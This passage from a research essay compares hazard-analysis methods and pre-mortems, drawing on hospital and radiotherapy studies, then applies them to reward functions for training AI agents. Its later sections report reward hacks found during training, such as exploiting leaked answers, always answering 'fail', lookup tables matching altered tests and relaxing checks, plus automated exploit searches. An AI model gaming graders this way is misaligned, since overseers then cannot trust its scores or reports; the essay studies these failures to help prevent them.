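| Could they last for the wrong length of time? | The targets keep reappearing, so the points never run out. |

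The diagram would also include the team, which decides when to stop training and which agent to keep. An analyst who saw that the team receives only the average score would ask for recordings of races.

An FMEA of the game's software might have missed the problem, because the score counter never malfunctioned. This table shows how the method works, but not that it would have succeeded in 2016, because anyone who fills it in today already knows about the lagoon. An analyst using STPA would also have asked how long the points last, but could have answered only by examining the game.

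### Comparing lists with reported incidents

Shebl and colleagues tested FMEA in 2009 with two teams from hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust. The teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then checked whether the teams had identified the types of failure found in 22 relevant incidents from the trust's database.

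Of the 22 incidents, 13 (59 percent) were of types the teams had listed. With so few incidents, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 77 percent. The 59 percent figure also combines the lists of two teams. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that the two teams mapped the process similarly but had few risks in common. One team alone would therefore probably have caught fewer incidents.

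Seven of the nine misses were omitted doses, in which a patient did not get the drug. The other two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route for giving the drug. All the incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, so omitted doses were already the most common type in the hospital's records when the teams did their analysis. The teams could have caught them by searching a database, without having to predict anything new. The designers of the CoastRunners reward could similarly have found the circling bicycle in the literature.

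In three studies of radiotherapy, hazard analysis caught similar shares of failures. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) compared an FMEA of treatment planning with 33 near misses and found that the FMEA had missed 13 of them, or 39 percent. The paper reports 17 percent because it divides the 13 misses by all 76 possible failures from either source, including 43 that nobody had reported.

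Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, checked a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) of lung cancer treatment against 38 incidents over two years. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, ran a fairer test of foresight because their German department finished its FMEA before collecting incident reports for 15 months.

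| Study | Incidents of a listed type | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 13 of 22 | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 of 33 | 61% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 25 of 38 | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues | 91 of 133 | 68% |

The German figure depends heavily on one common problem, organs that were missing from a treatment plan or wrongly marked on it, which accounted for 68 reports. The analysis looks less successful if we count kinds of failure instead of reports. Only 11 of the 23 listed kinds were reported, and the unmatched reports led the department to add 16 new ones. Staff reported incidents by choosing from buttons that showed the listed failures, which may have encouraged them to pick an existing label.

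All four rates depend on what staff choose to report. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6 percent of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patient records. Such underreporting could bias the catch rate either way, but it plausibly makes the lists look better than they are. Staff report what they recognise as an error, and they probably draw on the same ideas of error when they sit on an FMEA team, so a failure that nobody recognises would be missing from both the reports and the lists.

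### What the hospital teams overlooked

Twelve of Gilmore and Rowbottom's 13 missed failures look like things the team could have been expected to list. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were occasions when staff did not take a required image, and one was a failure to tell a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The other was a software fault that the manufacturer called rare and unpredictable.

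Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their discussions concentrated on wrong actions rather than omitted or late ones. The omitted doses fit this pattern. A flowchart shows the steps people take, so it is natural to ask how someone might do each step badly. In STPA, analysts first ask what happens if a command is not given. That question might have prompted a team to list omitted doses, but none of these studies tested this.

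Reviewers can make the same oversight with reward functions. A reviewer who reads a formula term by term may notice a term that rewards the wrong thing but miss an outcome that the formula neither rewards nor penalizes. For this reason, Knox and colleagues separately checked for missing attributes when they reviewed reward functions for driving.

The studies disagree about how much the missed failures matter. Yang and colleagues found that they were less severe than the failures on the list, and those in Gilmore and Rowbottom's study were also minor. But in the German study, the 16 additions had risk priority numbers similar to those of the original 23, so a team can't assume that the failures it missed are unimportant.

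FMEA teams also score how often they expect each failure to happen. Shebl's teams expected most of their failures to occur at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Either group could be right, because so many incidents go unreported. After 15 months, Kornek and colleagues had enough reports to justify raising one of their experts' 23 frequency scores. They could not show that the other 22 were wrong, but with so few reports, this is only weak evidence that those scores were right.

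### Two teams in one clinic

Incident reports don't include risks that have not yet caused trouble. So Potts and colleagues compared two lists of risks made on the same day for the same service, a group of London clinics that monitor patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One team spent two hours using SWIFT, and another spent six hours, including lunch, using a healthcare version of FMEA. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both had the same facilitators and the same map of the clinic's tasks.

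The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72, but the lists had little in common. Of the SWIFT risks, 17 had a clear match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match, and 33 had none. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match, including the risk of recording the wrong dose.

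Potts and colleagues used this overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed, using capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting wild animals. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and catches a second batch. If a third of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

For the clinic, Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match. By that rule, the FMEA group had found 17 + 11/2 = 22.5 of the 61 SWIFT risks, or 37 percent. The SWIFT group had found 16 + 14/2 = 23 of the 72 FMEA risks, or 32 percent. (The two overlaps differ slightly because one risk on one list sometimes matched two on the other.) Taking the average overlap of 22.75, and a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, the estimated total is

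(61 + 1) × (72 + 1) / (22.75 + 1) − 1 ≈ 190

Each group had therefore found roughly a third of the estimated total number of risks. Together they had listed about 110 different risks (61 + 72 − 22.75), or about 58 percent of that total.

### Why 190 may be too low

The formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. If some risks are hard for everyone to see, it underestimates the total number of risks. In the same way, a biologist underestimates the number of fish in a lake when some fish hide from nets and are rarely in either catch.

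Suppose the clinic had 390 risks. Each group has a 40 percent chance of noticing each of 140 fairly visible risks, but only a 4 percent chance of noticing each of the other 250. On average, each group would list 56 + 10 = 66 risks, and the two lists would share 22.4 + 0.4 = 22.8. These numbers are very close to the real ones, and the formula would again give a total of about 190, yet the two groups together would have found only 28 percent of the risks. The overlap therefore can't be used to distinguish a clinic with about 190 risks from one with 390, and a risk that no group could notice would not affect the numbers.

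The formula can also overestimate the total if two methods direct attention to different places, because their lists will then overlap less than they would by chance. Strict matching has the same effect if two groups describe one risk in different words. The two researchers who did the matching agreed only moderately at first, and added a category for partial matches to settle their doubts. The number of risks also depends on how finely people divide them, a problem that doesn't arise when counting fish. The estimate of 190 therefore suggests that one workshop misses many risks, but it shouldn't be treated as a count.

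It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the methods. The groups had different members, and one group had three times as long. Nine of the ten participants said they needed more time, and the SWIFT group listed 16 risks for the first task on the map but only five for the last.

### Risks outside the map

Potts and colleagues had other evidence about the clinics, including interviews, board minutes and investigations of earlier incidents. It strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, for instance when the clinic had to communicate with a family doctor. Both lists largely omitted these risks because the map covered only tasks the service itself controlled.

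Both groups worked carefully through the map they had, but the decision that hid the worst risks was made before either workshop began. The estimate of 190 also excludes these risks, because it covers only what groups working from that map might find. A reviewer who receives a reward formula without the environment is in a similar position.

However, scope does not explain every omission. The clinics take blood samples, yet neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries. Both groups also overlooked the possibility of a patient's own paper record disagreeing with the electronic one.

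### Missing branches on a fault tree

People who look at an incomplete list tend not to notice how much is missing. The best-known evidence is a 1978 experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, which they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from an unwanted event, in this case a car that would not start, into its possible causes.

One group of students saw a tree with six main causes, such as the battery and the ignition, and a seventh branch for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused, and gave "other" an average of 7.8. A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have moved the failures from those branches to "other", which would have raised its average to 46.8. The average only about doubled, and the students attributed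 much of the rest to the branches still shown.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for the bias, including that people trust the diagram they are given and that they don't think of the missing causes. They found that not thinking of the missing causes was a broad threat to such judgements.

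The people who sign off a hazard list are therefore poorly placed to judge whether it is complete. A template with eight categories may help a team find more flaws but also make the team too confident that no others exist.

### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Supporters of STPA argue that it suits modern systems better than older methods, because software often causes harm by doing the wrong thing rather than by breaking. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari reported that, in some systems, STPA had found faults that older methods had missed. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, thinks STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes.

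*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman et al., 2017) found a smaller difference when it applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen of these were the same, so together the methods found 30. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for delayed or missing signals, but the two methods identified about the same number of software errors.

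The capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 35 hazards here, so each method would have found around 60 percent and the two together about 85 percent. These figures are much better than the clinic's, perhaps because the braking system had few components and a clear diagram. But both analysts worked from the same description and could easily have missed the same hazards. No hazard from human error appeared on both lists, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to the system needing little human input. Drivers can still misunderstand such a system or rely on it too much, as the Tesla crash in Florida suggests.

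Only one person applied each method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. It also doesn't measure what share of real failures each method would catch, because Sulaman and colleagues compared the lists with each other and not with failures of real cars. A longer or more detailed list is useful only if some of the additions are problems that would otherwise have occurred.

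### STPA for frontier AI

Mylius argues for using STPA on frontier AI, the most capable current systems. According to Mylius, leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but do not describe a systematic way to identify hazards. To demonstrate the method, Mylius analysed a hypothetical company's safeguards against an AI agent that might leak its code, and found causes of failure that unstructured methods may miss.

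Those additional findings have not been tested against real failures. The scenario was hypothetical, and Mylius developed only four unsafe commands in detail, chosen to illustrate the method. No second team analyzed the same scenario with an unstructured method, so it is hard to know what such a team would have missed. Mylius recommends that companies run a small pilot and says a trial on a real system would be particularly valuable.

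The closest thing to such a trial in the article is a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a software service. They found defects that the company could probably have fixed in time to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known about them earlier. This is encouraging because the incidents were real and the effort was modest. However, the judgement that they were preventable was made after they happened, and the system was ordinary software rather than a trained model.

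Mylius also expects language models to take over some of the work, since STPA divides it into small tasks that a person can check. Graydon and Lehman, whom Mylius cites, studied the use of language models to write safety arguments and concluded that people should treat this use as experimental until research shows it is valid. Language models could certainly produce long lists quickly, but length is a poor guide to completeness. Two lists from the same model would probably miss some of the same failures, so a large overlap between them would not show that little was missing. A model's training data may also include the famous cases, which would make it look better at finding old failures than new ones.

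### From hospitals to trained agents

AI developers have an easier task than hospitals in one respect, because a reward function is usually short and exact. A reviewer can calculate the reward for a given behaviour, as Knox and colleagues did for the parked car. A team can also train an agent in a simulator to see whether a suspected flaw matters, without risking anyone's health. The comparison of FMEA and STPA suggests that structured methods may cover more of a small, well-documented system than of a busy clinic.

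Hazard analysis is harder for AI systems in other respects. The hospital teams were describing work they did every day, and nurses don't search for gaps in a list of hazards, as a learning algorithm in effect does. Failing to list an omitted dose as a hazard doesn't make it happen more often, but an agent that finds an unlisted loophole may learn to use it on every attempt.

A hazard review that catches 60 percent of loopholes would probably still miss at least one when an objective has several. Suppose an objective has five loopholes and the review has a 60 percent chance of listing each one, independently of the others. The chance of listing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The system may never find the missed loopholes during training, but the team could not count on that.

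Hospital results are thus a reasonable guide to how people list hazards, including their tendency to overlook omissions and anything outside the map, but a poor one to what share of reward function failures they would catch. That share could be higher for simple environments and much lower for complicated ones, and only a direct trial could measure it.

To compare the methods, organisers would mix unfamiliar objectives that had failed with others that had worked, and randomly assign teams to FMEA, SWIFT, STPA or an unstructured discussion of the same length. Each method would need several teams, so that one perceptive group didn't decide the result. Each team would submit a sealed list of the failure mechanisms it predicted. The organisers would then train agents on every objective, using more than one algorithm, and people who didn't know which method had produced each list would match the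 predictions to the failures. Audits of training environments already supply some of the material for this test.

The trial would also have to record false alarms and hours of work, because a team could catch almost every failure by listing hundreds of vague possibilities. It would need to be much larger than the hospital studies, such as the one by Shebl and colleagues, which had 22 failures. Reliably distinguishing a method that catches 60 percent of failures from one that catches 40 percent would take about 95 failures for each method, or somewhat fewer if every method covered the same objectives.

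## Whether pre-mortems improve foresight

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why, whereas in a hazard analysis it asks what could go wrong. A pre-mortem takes a few hours at most. The common claim that pre-mortems make people 30 percent better at spotting problems comes from an experiment that counted the reasons people gave but didn't check whether they were right.

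### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how a session works. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes writing down, on their own, all the reasons for the failure they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns adding a different one until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

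The leader of a pre-mortem on an AI objective would probably have to word the announcement of failure carefully. If the CoastRunners team had heard only that their project had failed, they might have written that the agent never learned to steer. The announcement "The boat has outscored every human player, and it is useless" would have pointed them towards the gap between scoring well and racing well.

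Klein mainly argues that pre-mortems make it safe for people to voice doubts about a plan, which they often keep to themselves. In one session, on software for planning military air campaigns, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. In another session, an executive noticed that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, though nobody had brought up time limits in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

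In both stories, someone present already knew the important fact. Getting people to share what they know is useful, but it is different from finding a flaw that nobody has noticed. If a team member at OpenAI had played the game and seen the targets reappear, a pre-mortem could have prompted them to mention it.

One theory of why assuming failure might help people think of new reasons for it comes from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, according to Rollier and Turner (1992) in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*. Weick suggested that when people treat a future event as if it were past, they can picture at least one way it came about, which reminds them of similar past events. In an experiment by Bavelas, people who wrote an itinerary for a professor who "took" a six-week trip to Europe produced more detailed and sensible itineraries than people who wrote one for a professor who "will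 take" the trip. A pre-mortem therefore tries to use the same tendency that causes hindsight bias, since causes come to mind more easily once the outcome seems settled.

### The 30 percent claim

Klein writes that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the claim when recommending pre-mortems to people who build machine-learning systems.

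*The premortem*, a chapter of an online book, corrects the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results don't show that people identified the reasons more accurately.

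A longer list of possible problems catches more flaws only if some of the added problems are real. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and a reviewer lists ten possible problems, of which four are real. The reviewer has caught 40 percent of the flaws and raised six false alarms. A list 30 percent longer has 13 entries. If the three extra entries are as likely to be real as the first ten, the reviewer will catch 5.2 flaws on average, or 52 percent. If all three are wrong, the catch rate stays at 40 percent and the number of false alarms rises to nine.

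In an experiment by Rollier and Turner, 64 people with an average of 20 years' business experience each wrote two strategic plans for small technology companies. They wrote one by looking ahead and the other by imagining that several years had passed and reconstructing how the company had succeeded. Looking back produced an average of 15.0 planning statements, 11 percent more than the 13.5 from looking ahead. Two retired planning executives rated all 128 plans on 18 questions, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods on any question. The average rating per statement was also about the same.

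This looks more like the optimistic case, in which the extra ideas are about as good as the rest. But the executives judged whether the plans seemed sound, not whether they would have worked. The two executives also agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.35), so their ratings could have missed a real difference. Participants also imagined success rather than failure. Klein expects a pre-mortem to make teams more alert to early signs of trouble, but looking back did not lead these planners to list more conditions to monitor.

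The half of the participants who wrote most often in the past tense, and so had perhaps engaged more fully with the exercise, did produce higher-rated plans when looking back. Rollier and Turner had not designed the experiment to compare such groups, so the result is only a hypothesis for further research to test.

### Confidence in a plan

Other trials measured how confident people were after a pre-mortem. In the best known, by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

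In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott used a simpler plan, in which a university responds to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Of the 53 students, one group did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had completely failed, another imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two, a large effect (d = 0.81). A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

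Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. They often are, but explaining why an imagined outcome happened also tends to make it seem more likely, whether or not it is. A pre-mortem might therefore reduce confidence in a sound reward function as much as in a faulty one. To find out, researchers would have to give people some plans that later worked and some that failed, and see whether pre-mortems lowered confidence more in the plans that failed.

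The recovery in confidence could also mislead a team that has found a solution for every problem on its list. The team may feel that it has dealt with all the risks, when it has dealt only with the ones it thought of. The students and mechanics who saw a fault tree with missing branches made a similar mistake.

Keysor and colleagues' conclusion that a small change in procedure led to better idea generation goes beyond their data. They report students' confidence and how well students felt they understood the plan, but leave analysis of the reasons students gave to future studies.

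### Fouls and torpedoes

In a trial that measured behavior rather than feelings, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises that required planning under time pressure. Half used a pre-mortem and half used a standard military method of checking a plan. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation, and took no longer to plan or act. This is encouraging, but the cadets may have become more careful in general without predicting the particular fouls they avoided.

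Two laboratory experiments in the same series compared pre-mortems with asking people for the worst case. Among 72 people working individually, the two methods did not produce significantly different numbers of reasons or solutions. Among 82 people who evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, alone or in groups, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team might gain more from using each briefly than from spending longer on one.

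Only one of the trials compared teams' predictions with what had actually gone wrong. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or pre-mortems. According to *The premortem*, the teams reviewed a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. They had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes. The scenario came from a historical project in which serious risks had gone unnoticed. A panel of senior academics checked whether the teams had identified those risks, without knowing which method each team had used.

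The pre-mortem teams identified these missed risks more often. They also suggested better changes to the plan and identified more risks that the panel scored highly for both creativity and plausibility. This is the best evidence that pre-mortems improve foresight, because the original engineers had missed the same risks. If some participants recognised the torpedo, random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly between the methods.

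The evidence is still limited. With 101 people in teams of four to six, there were only about 17 to 25 teams, all working on the same torpedo. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation, reports that pre-mortems were superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that other tests showed no clear advantage. Requiring creativity may also have disfavored mundane but important risks, such as the omitted doses that two hospital teams left off their lists.

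It is also unclear which part of the exercise helped. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before anyone speaks, whereas a few talkative people can dominate ordinary brainstorming. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people who brainstormed alone. Silent writing might therefore account for much of the benefit, and a team could do that without imagining a failure.

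### Records from working projects

*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US Department of Energy facilities, reviews 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. The pre-mortems identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. The projects' official registers ended up with 425 risks, of which 313 (74 percent) came from pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews of each stage of the work.

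EFCOG compared the pre-mortems with other lists of risks, not with what went wrong, so the 74 percent does not measure how many actual problems the pre-mortems foresaw. The pre-mortem also came first, so every obvious risk counted toward its share, and the later reviewers could add only what was left. In the reverse order, the stage-by-stage reviews might have had the higher share. The risks the reviews added were major, moderate and minor in roughly the same proportions as those on the pre-mortem lists.

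EFCOG concludes that pre-mortems identify risks "far more efficiently than other techniques". Its figures are not obviously better than those from the London warfarin clinics, where a group using SWIFT listed 61 risks in two hours. EFCOG's pre-mortems took about three hours on average, although that included working out how to handle each risk. The two groups may also have divided up risks differently.

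To prevent failures, teams also have to act on the risks they list in a pre-mortem. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed 68 people on ten teams that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main reasons was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams scaled back their designs. If those games later suffered from their complexity, the teams had already foreseen the problem.

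### Tools for imagining harm from AI

AI developers have their own aids for imagining what could go wrong. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes many templates for assessing an AI system's impact, including one that Microsoft uses before deploying products. *RiskLens* (2026) describes newer tools that use language models to suggest harms. AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could affect different groups of people, and ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles.

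Farsight comes closest to helping with objectives, because it works while a developer is still writing a prompt, the plain-language instruction for a model. It retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt, and suggests who might use the product and who might be harmed. A similar tool could have shown the circling bicycle to someone designing a reward for a boat race, if it had matched the two cases. *Farsight* (2024) reports a study of how the tool affected the ability of 42 people building AI prototypes at a large US technology company to identify harms, and how useful they found it compared with existing resources. People then rated how likely and how severe the harms were, which measures how plausible the harms seemed rather than whether they later occurred.

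Another approach compares a model's list with an outside source. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) used a large collection of news articles to identify the negative effects of AI that people were writing about, then examined which kinds of effect several language models generated. A model that does well has covered the concerns that appear in the press, but it may have learned them from similar articles. The press also seldom reports problems such as a flawed reward in an internal benchmark.

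There seems to be no published study, including from 2025 and 2026, that compares the harms predicted with such a tool for a system with what the system later did. Most of these tools are also meant for identifying harms to people and society. They may lead a team to ask who would suffer if a hiring model were unfair, but not whether the model's grader can be fooled.

### Testing pre-mortems on AI objectives

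Current evidence suggests that a pre-mortem will make a team less sure of its plan and often help it list more reasons for doubt. Klein's stories make it plausible that people had been keeping some of those doubts to themselves, and hearing them is worth an hour or two before an expensive training run. A team that finds nothing in a pre-mortem has learned little about whether its objective is safe, because nobody knows what share of specification failures the exercise catches.

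The missing experiment could be designed like a trial of hazard analysis methods, but it would also have to separate the effect of assuming failure from the effect of writing silently. Half of the teams would hear that the trained system had scored well but failed its users, and the other half would hear only that this might happen. Within each half, members of some teams would write alone before speaking, while other teams would start with open discussion.

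If the assumption of failure raised the catch rate from 40 to 52 percent, as in the optimistic example above, detecting the difference reliably would take about 270 failures in each half. Hospitals would need years to collect that many incidents, but AI developers can produce failures much faster by training agents in simulation.

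## Reward audits before training compared with what training finds

In autumn 2026, two AI developers described how they had checked their tasks before training and what their models exploited anyway. Both had used reinforcement learning to train language models in many environments. An environment here is a simulated task with its tools and grader, such as a faulty program to repair and the tests the repaired program must pass.

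### Flaws that surfaced during the Avalon-M1 run

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a model across 147 environments to work in teams of up to nine agents. They audited the environments before launch. Every one to three days during training, they examined rollouts (recorded attempts at each task) from between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. Over the run, they made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code.

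Some of these fixes dealt with crashes, faulty scoring or tasks that nobody could pass. The table covers only reward hacks. For each kind of flaw, it shows how many repositories needed at least one fix, and some repositories had several kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback on a wrong submission contained the right answer | 60 |
| Constant answers | Always answering "error" earned much of the score | 16 |
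| Delegation | A program that agents had to write from scratch called an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The project's history contained the fix | 14 |
| Reward design | Losing play earned as much as winning play | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stored the outputs for the public test cases | 2 |

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "The policy is the most thorough auditor", where the policy is the model in training. They first found many kinds of flaw in rollouts rather than by reading code. Alignment researchers would expect this, but it does not show what share of the flaws the first audits caught, because Zarov and colleagues do not report how many those audits found. If the audits had found 1,000 flaws, and each later fix dealt with one more, they would have caught at most 77 percent, and if they had found 50, at most 14 percent. The comparison also favours training, because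 the team had presumably fixed the flaws the audits found, so training could expose only those the audits had missed.

The most common flaw does not look hard to foresee. In one public set of coding tasks, the reply to every failed submission listed the hidden tests by name. Anyone who submitted a wrong answer and read the reply would have noticed. But a reviewer who read only the scoring rule would have missed it, just as someone who read only the scoring rule of CoastRunners would not learn that the targets reappear. Finding such leaks across 147 environments is slow work that requires little imagination.

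One of the lookup tables is a harder case. The agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The designers had expected agents to store the right outputs for the public test programs, so they regraded each compiler on altered copies of those programs, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing, which matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247. The best honest compiler scored 289.

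The designers had foreseen the mechanism and acted on it, but their fix covered only the versions of the trick they had thought of. When they made deeper changes, such as adding redundant parentheses, the table failed on 98.6 percent of the programs. Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new test programs for every build.

### A grader that rewards always answering "fail"

In another environment, agents had to write a graphics driver. Such a driver must compile valid shaders, which are small programs that control how a graphics chip draws an image, and reject faulty ones. In 93 percent of the compile tests that the agents could see, the correct result was a rejection.

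Suppose that every test counts equally. A driver that rejects everything then scores 93 percent. An honest driver that rejects 90 percent of the faulty shaders and accepts 60 percent of the valid ones scores

0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.60 ≈ 0.88

The honest driver does real work and scores lower. Youden's J, a statistic for judging yes-or-no tests, removes the problem by giving both kinds of case equal weight:

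J = share of faulty shaders rejected + share of valid shaders accepted − 1

A driver that rejects everything gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the honest driver gets 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5.

The actual scoring was more complicated but had a similar effect. The top three entries scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80 percent of those scores came from rejecting every shader. The best driver that didn't exploit the scoring this way scored 0.37.

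Safety engineers can fairly say that a simple check would have prevented this. Before training, someone could have counted the expected answers, or submitted a driver that always fails and looked at its score. Knox and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between a parked car and a crashed one. Zarov and colleagues now recommend such a check themselves, saying that constant, empty and do-nothing answers should all score about zero.

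Alignment researchers can reply that this check would not have been enough. One cryptography environment multiplied the pass rate on valid cases by the pass rate on invalid ones. A constant answer earns 1 × 0 = 0 under this rule, so a reviewer who tried only constant answers would have approved it. But tossing a coin for each case earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the available points. In a simulation the coin-tosser would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution. (Youden's J gives it 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.)

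A chemistry environment had a different weakness. The task was to identify which substances react to form a given product, and the score was based on the answer's chemical similarity to the correct substances. Submitting the product itself scored 0.67, while genuine but wrong attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Testing the reward with constant or random answers would not have exposed this.

The designers had to think of all these checks in advance, for 147 tasks. Any one of the flaws can look like carelessness afterwards, because each check takes minutes once someone has thought of it.

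### Searching for exploits before training

A team can also have an AI system look for exploits before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by the LLM-Core team at the electronics company Xiaomi, describes such an audit. In early experiments, the team's models had sometimes passed coding tests by finding a published fix instead of working one out. The team removed the leaks it knew about and then had a "hack agent" attack the environments.

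The team gave this agent examples of the earlier hacks and had it look for new ones. It found many exploits that the team had not seen in training or covered in its cleanup. The team fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses, and repeated the process until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment. During the final training runs, confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts for both models the team trained.

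The search found exploits that early training had not, which is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of the low rate the search explains because the team ran no comparison without the hack agent. The team had also trained its models on corrected examples of their own hacking and told them not to retrieve existing solutions. On certain coding tasks, an AI grader set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or outside answer, so training discouraged whatever hacks remained.

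The 2 percent figure also leaves out milder ways of gaming the tests. In separate experiments without the grader, models increasingly hid errors and relaxed checks to pass. Even at 2 percent, there could be about 500 confirmed hacks per training step, because each step involved about 25,000 attempts.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on small models in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The training objective was a reward model, which learns to grade answers from examples of what people prefer. Before the main training, they trained one copy of the language model to find answers that the reward model overrated, and a detector to recognise those answers. The table shows how often a model with 8 billion parameters then gamed coding tasks, for instance by writing the expected outputs into its program.

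| Use of the exploits found beforehand | Share of answers that gamed the task |
|---|---|
| None | 56.9% |
| Correcting the reward model before training | 32.3% |
| Reducing rewards during training when the detector suspected an exploit | 18.4% |

Searching for flaws in the reward before training and correcting them cut gaming by about two-fifths, but the model still gamed almost a third of the tasks. Using the same findings to screen answers during training worked better than using them only to correct the reward.

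### When a search finds nothing

Xiaomi's team stopped when its agent found no more exploits, but some may have remained. Zarov and colleagues used 2,698 MiMo coding tasks in their own run and found that 519 still contained the finished solution. Xiaomi has released about 3,000 coding tasks, so these are probably the same ones. However, the released tasks may not have gone through the same rounds of attack, and the leak may have been introduced when they were packaged for release.

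*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested this stopping rule more directly on KernelBench, a set of tasks that reward a model for making calculations run faster on graphics chips. One AI agent tried to fool the grader and another patched each flaw it found, until the attacker failed three times in a row. Two stronger models then attacked the patched grader.

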